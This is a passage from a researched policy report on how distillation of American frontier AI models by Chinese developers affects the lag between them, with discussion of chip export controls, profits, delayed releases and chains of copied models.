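lead in months = 13 × log₂(r) / log₂(16) = 3.25 × log₂(r)

A lead of 6.5 months corresponds to r = 4, which is why 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 13 months are a prediction, though, and distillation is only one possible reason the observed lag is shorter. Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently, learn from published research, or have more chips than outsiders think. IFP also calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model, where nobody was hiding the reasoning traces or closing accounts.

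In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI made a similar but looser estimate, guessing that distillation could cut the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. This only weakly supports IFP's figure because Epoch AI relied partly on the same R1 models. Distillation seemed to cut the pretraining those models needed several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so the estimate depends heavily on which ability is tested.

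Epoch AI therefore also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini did much worse on some benchmarks.

CNAS argues that the effect must be substantial because skilled companies in a very competitive market would be unlikely to run large campaigns for little benefit. It adds that China has relatively few suppliers of expert training data and practice environments, so American models may fill that gap. Both arguments make it likely that distillation helps, but neither shows that it accounts for most of the progress. The US agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, has the same weakness.

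In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a repeated cycle of copying and release explains the constant lag of a few months better than independent innovation does. But a constant ratio of computing power would also produce a constant lag, and Epoch AI thinks this is why the lag has changed so little.

The timing of the reported campaigns is a problem for the view that copying explains how close the followers are. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives approximate ECI gaps between the best American and Chinese models:

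| Date | Gap |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |

Most of the catching up happened before the large campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026. The number of exchanges rose from 16 million in Anthropic's February report to about 190 million in its September report, but most estimates show no matching fall in the lag. Even SCSP, a US think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, says that convergence doesn't establish causation.

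This evidence isn't decisive either. The counts include only what Anthropic detected, and answers collected in July may go into a model released months later. Copying might also have kept the lag steady while American companies were adding chips faster than Chinese ones.

Some independent writers think the effect is smaller than IFP's estimate suggests. Beren (2026) accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from frontier models give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can help a company catch up much more quickly, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February "very mixed". Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that distillation can improve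 models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain their progress.

Chinese developers have made advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's attention method and its GRPO algorithm. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, attributes part of China's progress to open publication, which lets developers build on one another's work. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

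The most direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the base models nor the training data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Patterns in test scores can't replace it because they have more than one possible explanation. For example, Chinese models are closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding is easier to copy, or because the companies put more effort into abilities they can sell.

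ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If ByteDance loses ground to rivals with similar computing power and later regains it by distilling, the change would roughly indicate how much copying helps.

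The new defences at Anthropic and OpenAI will be hard to use as another test because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time. If Chinese models now fall further behind, analysts will need to know how much computing power each company lost before they can attribute the wider gap to the loss of training data.

### Chip controls, profits and safeguards

The United States restricts chip exports partly to slow China's AI development. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that these controls are insufficient because distillation replaces much of the expensive work of training with cheaper imitation. By IFP's numbers, distillation reduces the effect of a 16-fold advantage in computing power to that of a fourfold one.

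The controls still matter under the same assumptions. If they halved the computing power of Chinese companies, the ratio would rise from 16 to 32 and the predicted lead would grow by 3.25 months, with or without distillation. Followers also need chips to run reinforcement learning on a student model and to serve customers. Besides copying, companies can get around the controls by using banned chips. According to the CFR, the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as well as on distilled data.

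Copying might also make it less profitable to develop new capabilities first. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman warn that American companies have to recover billions in development costs while competing with developers that avoided some of those costs. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on research computing since 2024, but acknowledge that the amount of capability transferred is disputed.

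So far, leading developers seem able to charge a good deal for being a few months ahead. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, between May and September 2025. The strongest open models of 2026 came out after that, so the share may have fallen. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Copying may hurt developers in second or third place more than the leader, since they have similar research costs but can't charge as much.

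Faster spread also gives society less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so software companies have about that long to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before an open-weight model can find them too. The UK's cyber agency expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to those of the leading closed models in 2027. Once developers have published a model's weights, they can't withdraw the model or monitor its users. A student model may also have lost its teacher's safeguards.

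Some companies judge the danger of a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models already make possible. According to Wildeford and Bearman, a capable open-weight model with weak safeguards raises that baseline, which could also make it easier for a leading American company to justify a riskier release of its own.

Hardware requirements slow the spread somewhat. Kimi K3's files take about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. A criminal group might be able to rent enough processors for the largest models, but it can't run them on an office computer.

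The same spread makes useful AI much cheaper for everyone else. Mozilla reports that an open model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. On a coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7 and roughly four points lower than Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. A small business or a university can also adapt an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Some of these savings would exist without distillation, since Chinese developers also compete on price and have worked hard on efficiency.

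### When the leader holds back or slows down

A copier can learn only from a model it can access, so Epoch AI lists restricted release among the limits on distillation. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to some breakthrough models before the public can use them.

In the invented example above, suppose the leader waits eight months instead of two before selling access. The copying route then takes 8 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 14 months. The follower would do better to work out the methods itself, which takes 13 months, so the leader's real lead grows from 8 months to 13.

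The lag between public releases would change in the opposite direction. It would shrink from six months without the delay to five months with it, so the follower would seem to have caught up slightly. Real figures may be distorted in the same way, though less severely, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead for this reason.

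Holding a model back is expensive because the developer earns nothing from customers who can't use it. People who do get access can also pass on what they see. The delay also doesn't protect against leaked ideas or stolen weights.

American policymakers worry that slowing development, which is different from delaying release, would let China take the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

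ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down by more than many people think. If new American models came out more slowly, followers who rely on them would have less to learn from. The relation between computing power and time also limits how much of the lead would be lost. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times, and IFP's figures would then predict a lead of 9.75 months instead of 13. Subtracting the same 6.5 months for distillation would leave 3.25 months, half of the 6.5 months that would remain without the cut. The actual loss might be smaller, since a follower close behind has less left to copy.

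Imitation alone can't take a follower past the leader's general level, though a student model can beat its teacher at particular tasks. Zhang similarly told his staff that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says some companies distilled Claude to save time instead of building their own infrastructure. They may need that infrastructure later if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

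This creates a conflict between two American aims. Better defences against copying may widen the lead at first, but they also push Chinese companies to develop capabilities they would otherwise have copied. Those companies would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would affect them less.

### Students that become teachers

A capability can keep spreading after the original model's owner has blocked every copier. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on answers from American models, other Chinese developers can distil from that model freely. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a longer route, in which Western developers improve their systems with Chinese open-weight models that allegedly learned from American ones. Sequoia invests in technology companies and argues for letting Western developers learn directly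 from American frontier models.

When models are trained on copies of copies, each step can lose some of the original ability. Suppose three students start at the same level, 40 points below the original teacher. The first learns from the teacher, the second from the first, and the third from the second, and each recovers 70% of the gap to the model it learns from. The first gains 28 points, the second 19.6, and the third 13.7. Real chains may do better, because each developer can filter out wrong answers and add reinforcement learning.

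Students further along a chain are often smaller too, so that they are cheaper to run. Epoch AI compared four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained directly on R1's answers. R1's size here is the number of parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Doctoral-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
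| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solved most of the mathematics problems, but its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Narrow skills may therefore be passed on much further than broad knowledge in a chain of smaller and smaller models. The comparison covers only one step from teacher to student, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over several.

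Rare answers are especially easy to lose. If a teacher gives a particular answer 1% of the time, a copier who collects 100 replies has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the student loses that answer, later models trained on the student's output can't learn it from that output. In the extreme form of this decline, which researchers call model collapse, repeated training on model-written text makes the output narrower and less accurate. Fresh human text and tasks with checkable answers can restore some of what was lost through repeated copying.

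Models that learn from one another may also become more alike. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Distillation would explain this, but so would training on web pages that contain chatbot answers.

The resemblance between a copy and its source matters when people use one model to check another. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three fail together on 0.1% of questions. If two of them have copied the third's mistakes exactly, all three fail together on 10%, and checking one against the others catches none of the mistakes.
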